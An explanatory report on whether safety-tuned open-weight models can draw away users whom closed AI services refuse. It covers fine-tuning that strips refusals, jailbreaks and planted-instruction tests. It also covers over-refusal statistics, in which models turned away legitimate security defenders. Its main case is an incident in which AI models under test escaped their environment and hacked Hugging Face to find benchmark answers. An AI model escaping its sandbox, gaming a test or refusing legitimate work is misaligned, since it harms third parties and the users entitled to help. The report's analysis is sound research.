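# Safety-tuned open-weight models as an alternative for users whom closed AI services refuse

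## What is the strategy, and who has tried it?

A safety-tuned open model is an AI model that its developer trains to refuse harmful requests and then publishes for anyone to download, run and modify. OpenAI released two such models in August 2025 under the name gpt-oss, and Meta followed with releases in August and October 2026. One argument for publishing them concerns users whom closed services such as ChatGPT refuse. These users can make the same request to a model they download from another company, which may have much weaker safeguards. Most of the strongest downloadable models come from China. *Towards European open digital ecosystems*, from the think tank CFG, described a field dominated by two Chinese families, DeepSeek and Qwen. If a good model with better safeguards were just as easy to download, some of those users might choose it instead. But releasing it would also make a capable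 model permanently available to everyone else.

### Weights, and what a closed service controls

A large language model consists of a long list of numbers, called parameters or weights, and a fairly short program that uses them. Developers set the weights by training, in which software runs enormous amounts of text through the model and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next word. Later rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions and to decline some of them. The weights store what the model has learned and determine how it behaves. The larger gpt-oss model has 116.8 billion weights, which take up 60.8 GiB according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), so they fit on a memory stick.

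An open-weight model has weights that anyone can download, run and modify, and its developer cannot recall it. Reuters' *OpenAI plans to release open-weight language model in coming months* (2025) distinguishes such models from open-source ones, whose developers also release the source code, training data and methods. In everyday use, people mostly ignore the distinction, and Meta's executives use "open source" for models released without their training data.

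A company that runs a closed service keeps the model's weights on its own servers. Users send text through an app or a programming interface, and the company controls what they get back. It can train the model to refuse some requests. It can also use a safety classifier, a separate model that flags disallowed prompts or answers so they can be blocked. Staff and software can monitor an account over weeks for patterns that no single message would reveal, and the company can then close the account.

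Meta's closed model Muse Spark illustrates how much a developer may rely on safeguards. In the April 2026 *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, Meta's safety staff judged that the model without safeguards probably reached their "high risk" category for chemical and biological threats. They cleared it for use inside the Meta AI assistant, at "moderate or lower" risk, only after adding trained refusals, mechanisms to detect and deter persistent misuse, and long-term monitoring of possible threat actors. Outside testers also found a handful of working jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals), and Meta patched most of them before launch.

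Some companies now restrict who can ask for certain kinds of help, as well as what users can ask. OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its GPT-6 Astra model had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with the right tools it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Wu (2026), in *OpenAI发布新款模型GPT-6 Astra*, reported that OpenAI opened the model first to business customers in a trusted-access programme and put tighter limits on some of its advanced cyber abilities. A security engineer outside the programme may therefore be refused help that a colleague inside it can get.

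Refused users are the people and organisations whose requests a closed service declines. Some want help with a crime, while others have asked for something harmless that looked harmful. On Meta's test of benign cybersecurity requests, the false-refusal score was 11.0 for Muse Spark, 10.5 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 2.4 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

When a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer rely on classifiers, monitoring, vetting or account bans, because requests to a downloaded copy never reach its servers. Only the built-in safeguards, those contained in the weights themselves, remain. These include trained refusals and deliberate gaps in the model's knowledge. For example, OpenAI filtered hazardous material, especially on biosecurity, out of gpt-oss's training data, reusing filters it had built for GPT-4o.

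Whoever downloads the weights can change them, though, and this takes far less computing than training the original model. The usual method is fine-tuning, or training the finished model a little further on a smaller set of examples. Training gpt-oss-120b took OpenAI 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 chips. For Meta's smaller Muse Glimmer, Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) lists a single H100 as the practical minimum for a light form of fine-tuning. The procedure is the same whether the examples are medical notes or compliant answers to harmful questions. CFG called the effort needed to remove guardrails "minimal" and counted thousands of copies already in circulation from which outsiders had removed the refusals. OpenAI acknowledged that determined attackers could fine-tune gpt-oss past its refusals, and that the company could then neither add mitigations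 nor revoke access.

Without the server-side layers, honest users also have more work to do. A business that builds a product on gpt-oss has to supply its own filters and monitoring if it wants the protection that ChatGPT's users get by default, which is why OpenAI called its safety document a "model card" rather than a "system card". A developer can publish a safety classifier alongside the model, as Meta has done with its Llama Guard series, but whoever runs the model decides whether to use it.

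### Four premises

Displacement occurs when a closed service refuses users and they move to an open-weight model with weaker safeguards. Safety-tuned open models can remedy this only if four things are true.

1. Refused users do move to open-weight models, in numbers that matter. They could also rephrase the request, try a rival closed service or give up.
2. A fair share of them would accept a safety-tuned model, even though less restricted ones sit on the same download sites.
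3. The built-in safeguards survive in use, so that the model people actually run still declines what its developer trained it to decline.
4. The release adds little dangerous capability to the open pool, the stock of all open-weight models available for download at the time. The quantity at issue is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible.

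Each premise can fail on its own, and each is discussed separately below. The first three are multiplied together. Suppose, for illustration, that half of the refused users with harmful aims turn to open models, that one in five of those would settle for a safety-tuned one, and that its refusals hold for half of those who do. The release then changes the outcome for one in twenty of the refused users with harmful aims (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.05). The added capability is not reduced by these fractions, because it is in the open pool from the day of publication even if no refused user switches.

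The second premise looks doubtful even before any data comes in. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to follow its own safety policies, and *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that the models performed comparably to OpenAI's frontier models on internal safety tests. A person whom ChatGPT refused because of what they asked should expect much the same answer from gpt-oss. The strategy offers more to someone refused for another reason, such as a filter that misfired or a vetting scheme that does not admit them. A hospital that may not send patient records to an outside server also has good reason to use an open-weight model, but it is not a refused user.

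Developers can check the fourth premise before release, while they can still change their plans. Testing only the finished model is not enough, because a model that refuses every question about pathogens scores zero however capable it is. Developers can also test a helpful-only variant, which is trained not to refuse. A more demanding test is worst-case fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model on material from a dangerous field to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. OpenAI calls its version malicious fine-tuning (MFT) and compares the result with the High threshold in its Preparedness Framework, the level at which a capability significantly increases existing routes to severe harm. How reassuring a pass is depends on elicitation, the testers' effort to bring out the model's full ability through training, tools or extra computation.

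### The releases

Meta became known in this field for Llama, a family of open-weight models it launched in February 2023. Nolan (2026), in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, credited Llama with giving outside developers strong models and winning Meta influence over the wider field, even as rivals earned more by selling access to closed models.

In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its GPT-2 model for fear of misuse, and after GPT-2 it published no open-weight language model for more than five years. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a cheap and capable open reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that month that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*). He announced a forthcoming open-weight model at the end of March, and in July he postponed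 its release for more safety tests.

OpenAI released the two gpt-oss models on 5 August 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, a free licence that permits commercial use and modification, together with a usage policy. The larger has 117 billion parameters and the smaller 21 billion. Both use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters (5.1 billion and 3.6 billion respectively) work on any one word or word fragment, which reduces the computation needed to run them. The larger fits on one 80 GB graphics chip, and the smaller needs 16 GB of memory, which a good laptop has. OpenAI rated the larger close to o4-mini, a compact closed model it was then selling, on core reasoning tests. It published the weights after concluding that its own maliciously fine-tuned versions stayed below the High threshold.

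OpenAI's stated reasons for releasing open-weight models were mainly practical. Developers could run and customise the models on their own infrastructure, and early partners, including the telecoms company Orange and the data company Snowflake, were exploring uses such as hosting the models on their own premises for data security. OpenAI also cited emerging markets, poorly funded sectors and small organisations that lack the budget or flexibility for proprietary models. The commercial risk was small because, as Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis, whom Goldman quoted, pointed out, OpenAI had used only publicly known components and so gave away none of the techniques behind its best closed models.

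Meta, meanwhile, moved away from open weights on 8 April 2026, when its new Superintelligence Labs presented Muse Spark as a proprietary model. Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described it as a clean break from Llama. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, promised at the time that the Muse family would later include open models. The "high risk" finding on chemistry and biology would have been reason enough to keep the weights private, since Meta's detection and monitoring work only on requests that reach its servers.

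The next American release was Inkling, the first model from Thinking Machines, the start-up of OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati. The company published its full weights on 15 July 2026. According to Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model*, the company was betting that businesses want a model they can adapt to their own data, at lower cost and on hardware they control, and did not present Inkling as the strongest model available. It offered Inkling for fine-tuning on its own platform, Tinker. In the last phase of training, it used data generated by existing open models, including Kimi K2.5 from the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI. Part of Inkling's behaviour therefore comes from a model of the kind it would supposedly replace, which makes it harder to treat American models as a separate, safer group. For a lighter model, Inkling-Small, Thinking Machines offered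 a preview first and promised the weights after testing. This is a modest case of staged release, in which a developer widens access in steps, from vetted users to a monitored service to published weights, as evidence allows.

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from (trained to imitate) the larger Muse Spark. Meta released Glimmer under the Apache 2.0 licence, which the programmer Willison (2026), in *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, welcomed as an improvement on the "janky" Llama licences. Meta built the model for agents that run on the user's own machine. It reasoned that software which manages a schedule, drafts replies and organises files "needs deep access to your context", and that people may prefer to keep that context on their own machines.

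On 15 October Meta released a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active at a time. Two linked Apple desktop computers can run it, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026). Meta's own licence makes the model free for many developers but limits commercial use. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies it as Muse Spark 1.2, which in August had been the most advanced model that Meta offered. By October Meta had a stronger model, Muse Wonder, which it kept closed. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, said the company generally does not open its most advanced technology, for reasons of security and performance.

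Muse Spark Open is the hardest of these releases to reconcile with its developer's earlier statements. In April, Meta reduced the first Muse Spark's risk from "high" to "moderate or lower" partly through detection and monitoring on its own servers. In October it published the weights of a later version, and those measures cannot work once someone runs a private copy. Meta gave the model extra safety training because of the open release and stated that it met the release thresholds in the company's risk framework. Meta may now be relying entirely on better refusals, in which case the model's safety depends on whether they last. Or it may have decided that the model adds little to what is already available. The April report offers some support for the second explanation. On Meta's tests of the bottlenecks to biological threats, one unnamed open model scored 56.3 and Muse Spark 50.0, although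 Muse Spark led on the chemical equivalent by 66.7 to 53.3. The October announcement contains no figures that would show which explanation is right, but it refers readers to the model card and promises a full evaluation report. On the same day PyTorch, which makes the most widely used software for training such models, published support for fine-tuning this one.

Other Western developers also publish weights. Google releases the Gemma family, and Hugging Face compared Muse Glimmer with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4. The French company Mistral has released Large 4, a trillion-parameter model that Kitson described as a challenge to Chinese dominance of the field. The releases that OpenAI listed between 22 September and 4 November 2026 include several new GPT-6 models but no successor to its open-weight gpt-oss.

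### What the developers gave as their reasons

Nearly all of these launches emphasised cost, customisation and control of data. These are valid reasons to want an open-weight model, but they are unrelated to refusals. A company that downloads gpt-oss to save money was probably never going to make requests that a closed service would refuse.

National influence is the next most common theme. OpenAI wrote that open-weight models made in the United States help to expand "democratic AI rails", and at the launch, Altman spoke of an American open AI stack built on democratic values. Zuckerberg was blunter about the competition. In an essay that accompanied Muse Glimmer, he argued for making American open models the best in the world and for removing hurdles, such as limited access to training data, that he thinks hold American developers back against Chinese ones. He also argued for distributing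 power more widely. *Five Takeaways From Zuckerberg's 6,500-Word Manifesto on AI* (Griffin and Wagner, 2026) quotes his objection to the idea that the only safe path is "an extreme concentration of power". That objection is in tension with Meta's decision to keep Muse Wonder to itself.

Safety is also among the reasons given, but mostly as a benefit to research. OpenAI avoided putting direct training pressure on gpt-oss's written reasoning so that outsiders could study how to monitor it. It also offered $500,000 in prizes for newly discovered safety problems and spoke of raising safety standards across the field. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further in July 2026 when he promoted an open letter from 35 companies, including Microsoft, against over-restricting open models. He wrote that such models "strengthen safety and cybersecurity" and "enable sovereignty" (quoted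 in Tech Policy Press' *Is open source AI really the dangerous path*). Nvidia sells chips for running both open and closed models, so it benefits from having many buyers.

None of the launch announcements for gpt-oss, Inkling, Muse Glimmer or Muse Spark Open gives displacement as a reason, and their makers did not set out to attract people whom closed services had refused. Zuckerberg came closest when he wrote, as Nolan reported, that restricting access to foreign open models would not be effective and that better American ones were the answer. This resembles the displacement argument because it proposes to win users over with a better product instead of a ban. But he distinguished models by country rather than by safeguards, so even a Chinese model with excellent safeguards would be one to compete against. Wang told reporters that he expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and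 that he would welcome foreign adoption of its core principles. Those developers could spread its safeguards by keeping the refusals, but they are equally free to remove the refusals and keep the rest of the model.

A release can draw refused users away from weaker models even if nobody planned it. But a developer that is not aiming at refused users has little reason to design for them or to count how many switch.

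The clearest statement by an AI executive that an open release could crowd out other open models predates all of these launches and concerns competition rather than safety. In an email to OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022, which came to light in the lawsuit Musk v. Altman, Altman proposed releasing a model of roughly GPT-3's ability that would run on consumer hardware, before Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, or somebody else did (reproduced in Willison, 2026). He thought this would "discourage others from releasing similarly-powerful models" and make it harder for new efforts to find funding. This approach targets suppliers. If a good free model already exists, a rival gains less by paying to train another, and users never get the chance to choose a worse-protected one. The idea went untested at the time, because OpenAI released no such model until gpt-oss,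 nearly three years later. By then Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot had all published their own.

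## Who turns to an open model after a refusal, and would a safety-tuned one serve them?

Hugging Face, an American company that hosts a large public library of AI models and datasets, has given a detailed first-hand account of switching to an open model after a refusal. In July 2026 its security team was investigating a break-in when closed models refused to help, and the team finished the work with a Chinese open-weight model.

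### The Hugging Face intrusion

The intruder uploaded a malicious dataset to Hugging Face. When the company's servers processed it, two flaws in that process allowed the dataset to run its own code. The intruder then took control of the underlying machine, collected passwords and access keys, and moved through several of the company's internal computing clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, which carried out many thousands of small actions from many short-lived sandboxes (isolated computing environments). The company's AI-based monitoring detected the attack.

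The security team then had to establish what the intruder had touched. It used language models to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, reconstruct the timeline, list the compromised credentials and separate real damage from decoys. The team first tried closed models from commercial providers, but the providers' guardrails blocked the requests because they contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code. Hugging Face said the guardrails "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". It did not name the models in its disclosure, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, identified them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable.

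The team switched to GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai had released in June, and ran it on Hugging Face's own hardware. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days. In a later timeline, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face reported about 17,600 recovered actions between 9 and 13 July. It said open-weight models, particularly GLM-5.2, had deciphered most of the code that the intruder had encrypted. Because the model ran locally, the attacker's data and the stolen credentials in it never left Hugging Face's systems.

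Hugging Face advised other defenders to vet a capable model and have it ready on their own hardware before an incident, but wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, went further and said that they "let us do that work without asking anyone's permission" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, saw the case as a reason to loosen limits on American models. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, pointed out that a ban on Chinese models would have left Hugging Face with only the models that had refused.

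When Hugging Face disclosed the attack, it didn't know which model was responsible. It considered a jailbroken closed model and an unrestricted open-weight one, but the attack came from neither. OpenAI (2026) announced on 21 July that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype, which it had been testing on a hacking benchmark with reduced refusals and without its usual classifiers. The models escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face to look for the benchmark's answers. In an August technical report, OpenAI attributed most of the activity to the prototype and described many agents passing each other credentials over an improvised message board. The episode therefore shows a legitimate user, but not a malicious one, moving to an open model after a refusal.

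Capability alone may have ruled out a safety-tuned model for the work GLM-5.2 did. Running gpt-oss on local hardware would have kept any provider's filter from blocking the logs, but gpt-oss was eleven months old by then, and even the larger model was only about as capable as o4-mini. GLM-5.2 reportedly matched Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Inkling, a newer American option, came out two days after the intrusion ended. The team needed a model that would read attack logs, but that model could still have safeguards, as GLM-5.2 did. It fully refused 71.6% of openly malicious requests in the agent tests of *K2-Horizon* (2026), a technical report on a rival open model.

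### Complaints from other defenders

Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI and a campaigner for open models, had a similar experience, though not in an emergency. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), he describes a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source AI agent he had helped to create. His team tried Anthropic's Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Both refused, though Codex mapped out the likely lines of attack before stopping. One of the two tools also tried to switch to a less capable model. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model.

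Unlike Hugging Face, Ng's team had no secrets to protect by running a model locally, because OpenWorker's code was already public. The refusals alone therefore account for the switch, though Ng had a stake in the choice of tools because he was promoting OpenWorker, the software in which he ran the open models. In an earlier letter, *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), he accepted that models should decline to give detailed directions for hurting people or to help with clearly criminal acts. A safety-tuned model that refused only such requests would presumably have suited him.

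Other security professionals had the same trouble that summer. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) mentions that defenders commonly face high refusal rates across frontier models. Valentina Palmiotti, a researcher at IBM's X-Force security team, complained that Fable "rejects any request that could be tangentially cyber related", even one to read a blog post (quoted in *Cybersecurity researchers aren’t happy about the guardrails on Anthropic’s Fable*, 2026).

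A government ban on a model is different from a refusal, but it leaves defenders with the same alternatives. In June the US government used export controls to block distribution of Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5, after reports that someone had got past Fable's cyber guardrails. The Next Web's *OpenAI paused a model over cyber risk on Friday* reports that about 100 security researchers signed an open letter arguing that this took the best models away from defenders without removing any real risk. The consultancy Luta Security argued that attackers would carry on with open-weight and foreign models.

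### Three groups of refused users

All of these people are legitimate users whom a service refused by mistake. Other users want lawful material that a provider has chosen not to supply, and others intend harm. A model that also refuses requests would serve each group differently.

Mistaken refusals are the easiest to measure, because researchers can start with requests that are certainly legitimate. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 exchanges from an American student competition in which teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests. The rate was 19.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 10.2% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta had trained to refuse harmful requests. Refusal rates were highest for some of the most useful work,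 at 43.8% for requests about hardening a system and 34.3% for those about analysing malware.

Students who said they were authorised, for example by writing that they were on the defending team, were refused more often, 21.8% of the time against 11.6% for the rest. When the researchers rephrased those requests to leave the statement out, the rate fell to 13.7%. Campbell and colleagues suspect that models have learned to treat claims of authorisation as a jailbreaking trick. There is some reason to distrust such claims, because the wording of a request often doesn't show who is asking. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a request to scan a private codebase for common vulnerabilities, which could be routine testing or the first step of a break-in.

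A safety-tuned open model looks promising for these users. If the three models in the competition faced comparable requests, Llama would have answered at least two-thirds of what Claude refused, because its refusal rate was a third of Claude's. The models are old, so the results are weak evidence about current ones, but they show that a developer can train a model to refuse and still turn away far fewer defenders than a stricter competitor does.

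Some users want lawful material that a provider bars, such as explicit fiction. A more accurate filter would not help them, because the provider intends to refuse these requests. A safety-tuned model might serve them, depending on whether its developer also prohibits that material.

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares Beam, the American start-up's first open-weight model, with its rivals. Contractors wrote conversations, about half of them adversarial, that contained harmful requests in 15 categories of harm. Reflection ran these on each model, and an AI judge checked whether the model refused or "pivoted", meaning it helped with a safer goal instead. A vague or partial answer counted as an answer. Reflection also tested the models on 100,000 ordinary prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's chat models, to see how often each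 one refuses in everyday use.

| Model | Ordinary prompts refused | Biological weapons: refused or pivoted | Cyberattacks: refused or pivoted | Adult sexual content: refused or pivoted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.3% | 78.1% | 81.2% | 90.1% |
| Muse Glimmer | 4.2% | 87.4% | 87.8% | 71.4% |
| Beam | 2.3% | 83.3% | 88.9% | 96.0% |
| Inkling | 2.1% | 63.5% | 80.2% | 87.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 2.4% | 63.0% | 67.0% | 78.1% |
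| Qwen 3.8 Max | 2.3% | 61.1% | 79.6% | 71.7% |
| GLM-5.2 | 2.2% | 57.0% | 71.7% | 65.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1.7% | 43.5% | 48.8% | 50.5% |

These tests come from a competitor and follow its own policy. The last category also mixes lawful pornography with unlawful or abusive material, such as sexual content about real people without their consent. Even so, gpt-oss was stricter on adult content than on biological weapons, the opposite of what would suit a model meant to attract people who would otherwise download something less safeguarded. Someone who writes erotica gains nothing by switching from ChatGPT to gpt-oss and has an obvious reason to try DeepSeek, which is also more willing to discuss weapons. Muse Glimmer is more suitable because it is firm on weapons and looser on sex, though it still refused about seven in ten of the sexual requests.

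A developer could go further and reserve refusals for severe harms. That would make the model more attractive to this group with no obvious loss of security. But it would hurt the developer's reputation, since the company's name would be on a model that produces pornography.

Users who intend harm have the least reason to stay with a model that refuses. gpt-oss declined about four in five of the harmful cyber requests, while DeepSeek V4 Pro declined about half, and switching between them takes one more download. The gap is wider in biology. On BioTIER, a test from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of high-risk requests, Beam 64.6% and gpt-oss 61.3%, while none of the other ten models that Reflection tested refused more than 35.9%. An attacker refused by one of the top three can switch to any of those ten.

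A safety-tuned model might still stop people with harmful aims who are impulsive or unskilled and use whatever a product offers by default, but only if its refusals withstand some persistence. Reflection simulated malicious users who gave an AI agent an innocent task and then pressed it towards a harmful one over up to 15 turns, excluding weapons and cyberattacks. gpt-oss gave in 47.0% of the time, compared with 18.6% for Muse Glimmer, 13.7% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 4.4% for the newer DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. A harmful user might well stay with gpt-oss because it can be persuaded to comply.

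### Would the same people meet the same refusals?

A model strict enough to be safer may refuse the same people who left a closed service because of its strictness. Judging by the everyday refusal rates in the table, this seems to be a minor problem. gpt-oss refused more ordinary prompts than any other model in the comparison, but still only 4.3%, about two and a half times DeepSeek V4 Pro's rate. Some of those refusals were probably correct, because a few harmful prompts remain in WildChat.

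But refused users don't send average prompts, so the relevant figure for them is how often an open model refuses requests that a closed service has already refused. Suppose a closed service refuses 5 of every 100 ordinary prompts and gpt-oss refuses 4.3. If the two sets barely overlap, gpt-oss would answer nearly all of the prompts the closed service refused, but if all 4.3 are among the 5, it would also refuse 86% of them. The overlap is probably large for ChatGPT users, since gpt-oss follows the same policies. OpenAI found that it scored within one or two points of o4-mini on the company's standard test of disallowed requests.

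Tests with borderline prompts are closer to what refused users ask. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 120 models and found that those with stronger safety training systematically refused more harmless requests. Both gpt-oss models did well on most of its over-refusal tests but notably badly on OR-Bench, whose safe questions come close to forbidden subjects such as self-harm, harassment and violence. In biology, gpt-oss did better, answering at least 97.7% of BioTIER's 144 benign questions, some of them on sensitive subjects, in line with its rivals. However, BioTIER counts refusal as the correct response to its high-risk requests, including 149 about legitimate but exploitable research. A model that follows this policy would refuse those requests even from a scientist with an honest reason to ask.

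Beam shows the same tension within one model. It refused only 2.3% of ordinary prompts, but on Reflection's harder test it complied with 87.7% of clearly harmless requests and 70.8% of permissible borderline ones. One stage of its safety training raised its refusals of harmful requests by 8.3% and lowered its compliance with harmless ones by 10.5%. A later stage restored most of the lost compliance but undid about half of the increase in refusals. In an earlier experiment, Reflection applied the same safety training to models of 100 billion and 501 billion parameters. The larger one wrongly refused about half as often, and its performance on harmful requests fell by only 3.1%. If that holds generally, mistaken refusals should become less of a problem as open models grow, at least for those who can afford to run the large ones.

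There is also a good reply to the whole objection. Many people leave closed services because of problems that a safety-tuned model can fix, such as crude filters. When a message trips Fable's guardrails, the chat pauses and shows a notice that safety measures flagged the message for cybersecurity or biology. The flag appears to come from a classifier outside the model. With a downloaded model, these users would face only trained refusals, where the model can take the whole request into account.

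Cost and privacy are the other reasons people leave closed services. People who leave for these reasons haven't strictly been refused, but without a safety-tuned option they would choose among the same Chinese models, and everyone who uses the products they build would get those models' weaker refusals. gpt-oss is a less obvious choice for them than it was in 2025. Reflection planted instructions in emails and other material that an agent reads, such as an instruction to forward a security code to a stranger. gpt-oss obeyed in 32.5% of the trials in one environment and 38.6% in another, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash never did. With a short protective instruction, the rates fell to 5.2% and 11.6% for gpt-oss, and to 0.0% and 0.5% for Muse Glimmer. A company that wants an agent to handle private correspondence has good reason to care more about resistance to planted instructions than about refusals.

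It is hard to establish how many people leave for each reason. Closed providers do not know where users go after a refusal, and download sites do not record why people download a model. Campbell and colleagues had only single exchanges, so their data cannot show what a student did after a refusal. WildChat records what people asked hosted models, which may differ a good deal from what they ask a model on their own machine. The accounts from Hugging Face and Ng show that some skilled, legitimate users do switch to open models after refusals, but not how often. Measuring this directly would require following the same people through the switch. A service that offers closed and open models through one account would be well placed to do this, because it could see when a user sends a refused prompt straight to another model.

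### Vetted access to less restricted closed models

Legitimate users could also get help without leaving closed services if the provider verified their identity and then relaxed its safeguards. OpenAI does this for security work through its Daybreak programme. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes two tiers, introduced on 10 August. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders general-purpose models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, without the system-level cybersecurity filters, and OpenAI recommends it for work such as malware analysis and incident response. Daybreak Red adds GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is trained to find and exploit vulnerabilities and to refuse less. Applicants must pass identity checks, sign legal attestations, and accept monitoring and limits on use. Since September, individual members have also needed a hardware security key.

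OpenAI measured how often each version completes advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its normal safeguards and 2.0% through Daybreak Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0%. Removing the filters made almost no difference to the most dangerous requests because the trained refusals stopped nearly all of them.

A user who downloads the weights of a safety-tuned model gets something like Sol without its filters. By analogy, such a model could help with much of a defender's ordinary work, where OpenAI says its own filters get in the way, but would still refuse a professional who needs working exploits. One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a tool that gets past the password store on a Mac and decrypts the browser's cookies, which GPT-5.6-Cyber helps with and Sol does not. A penetration tester and a thief could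 send that request in identical words, so OpenAI relies on checks on the person to tell them apart. The developer of an open-weight model cannot check its users, so it has to choose one level of refusal for everyone.

Vetting takes time, which a company under attack doesn't have. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its trusted-access programme only after the intrusion was over. The provider also decides who qualifies, and users who want barred but lawful material can't apply, since the programme covers only security work. Vetted users must still send their data to the provider. If Hugging Face had used such a programme in July, it would have sent its attack logs and stolen credentials to an outside company, possibly the one whose models had just broken in. An organisation that must keep such material in house needs a model on its own hardware, and a safety-tuned one would be enough if it is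 capable and doesn't refuse to read the logs.

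## What does worst-case fine-tuning test, and what did it find for gpt-oss?

*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make gpt-oss before the company published it in August 2025. They trained private copies of the larger model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, then ran them through OpenAI's tests for its own most advanced models. The results bear on the fourth premise, that a release adds little dangerous capability to what open models already provide. All the gpt-oss scores date from August 2025, and both open and closed models have improved a great deal since.

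### The limits of testing the released version

Developers of earlier open-weight models, including Google with Gemma and Meta with Llama 3, estimated possible harms by reporting how often the finished model refused unsafe prompts. That rate describes only the released version. CFG's *Can open-weight models ever be safe* reports hundreds of gpt-oss copies without refusals, and the original's refusal rate doesn't show what those copies can do.

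One of OpenAI's biology tests consists of long-form questions about the stages of creating a biological threat. The released gpt-oss scored 0.0 because it refused to answer them. After OpenAI removed the refusals, the model scored 62.5, according to Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, an automated summary that transcribed the values in the paper's charts. OpenAI roughly estimates that a human expert would score 20. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research group FAR.AI, uses the term "safety gap" for the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model with them removed. By that definition, the gap for gpt-oss on this test was 62.5 points.

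Refusals also affect tests of closed models. When SecureBio compared an unreleased model with others on two of its biology tests, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of the questions. On the questions they did answer, both outscored the unreleased model.

Testing a copy of the model that doesn't refuse requests can still understate the danger, because attackers can also train the model further and give it tools such as web search. OpenAI had long held that tests of an open model should "reflect the range of ways that downstream actors can modify the model", including fine-tuning.

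### The assumed attacker

How capable fine-tuning can make a model depends on who does it. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good reinforcement learning infrastructure, the ability to collect specialised data, and a seven-figure dollar computing budget. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, software scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI ran the experiment on the same in-house reinforcement learning system it uses to train its own reasoning models, and few attackers would have one as good.

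The researchers also capped the attacker's abilities by assuming that the attacker cannot train a model of gpt-oss's quality from scratch. Someone who could do that would gain little from downloading gpt-oss. The attacker probably lacks the expertise, the data and the many trial runs that come before a successful one, more than the money. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, the 2.1 million chip-hours that went into gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million, which is also a seven-figure sum.

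This attacker might train the model to stop refusing requests, to be more capable in a particular field, or both. Training for capability need not be malicious. A laboratory that fine-tunes gpt-oss to be better at ordinary biology may also make it better at dangerous biology.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks three categories of risk, and the study covered two. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives novices meaningful help, beyond what they could get otherwise, in creating known biological threats. A novice could not have carried out OpenAI's fine-tuning, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that even assembling some of the data took more expertise than a novice is likely to have. But one skilled team could do the work and share the resulting model, so it makes sense to assume a skilled attacker even when the worry is about unskilled users. In cybersecurity,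 OpenAI expected most catastrophic harm to come from advanced groups that use AI to scale up operations they already know how to run.

The researchers left out the third category, AI self-improvement, because gpt-oss was far from the High threshold there. The model already had extensive training on software and research tasks, so a little more training was unlikely to change much.

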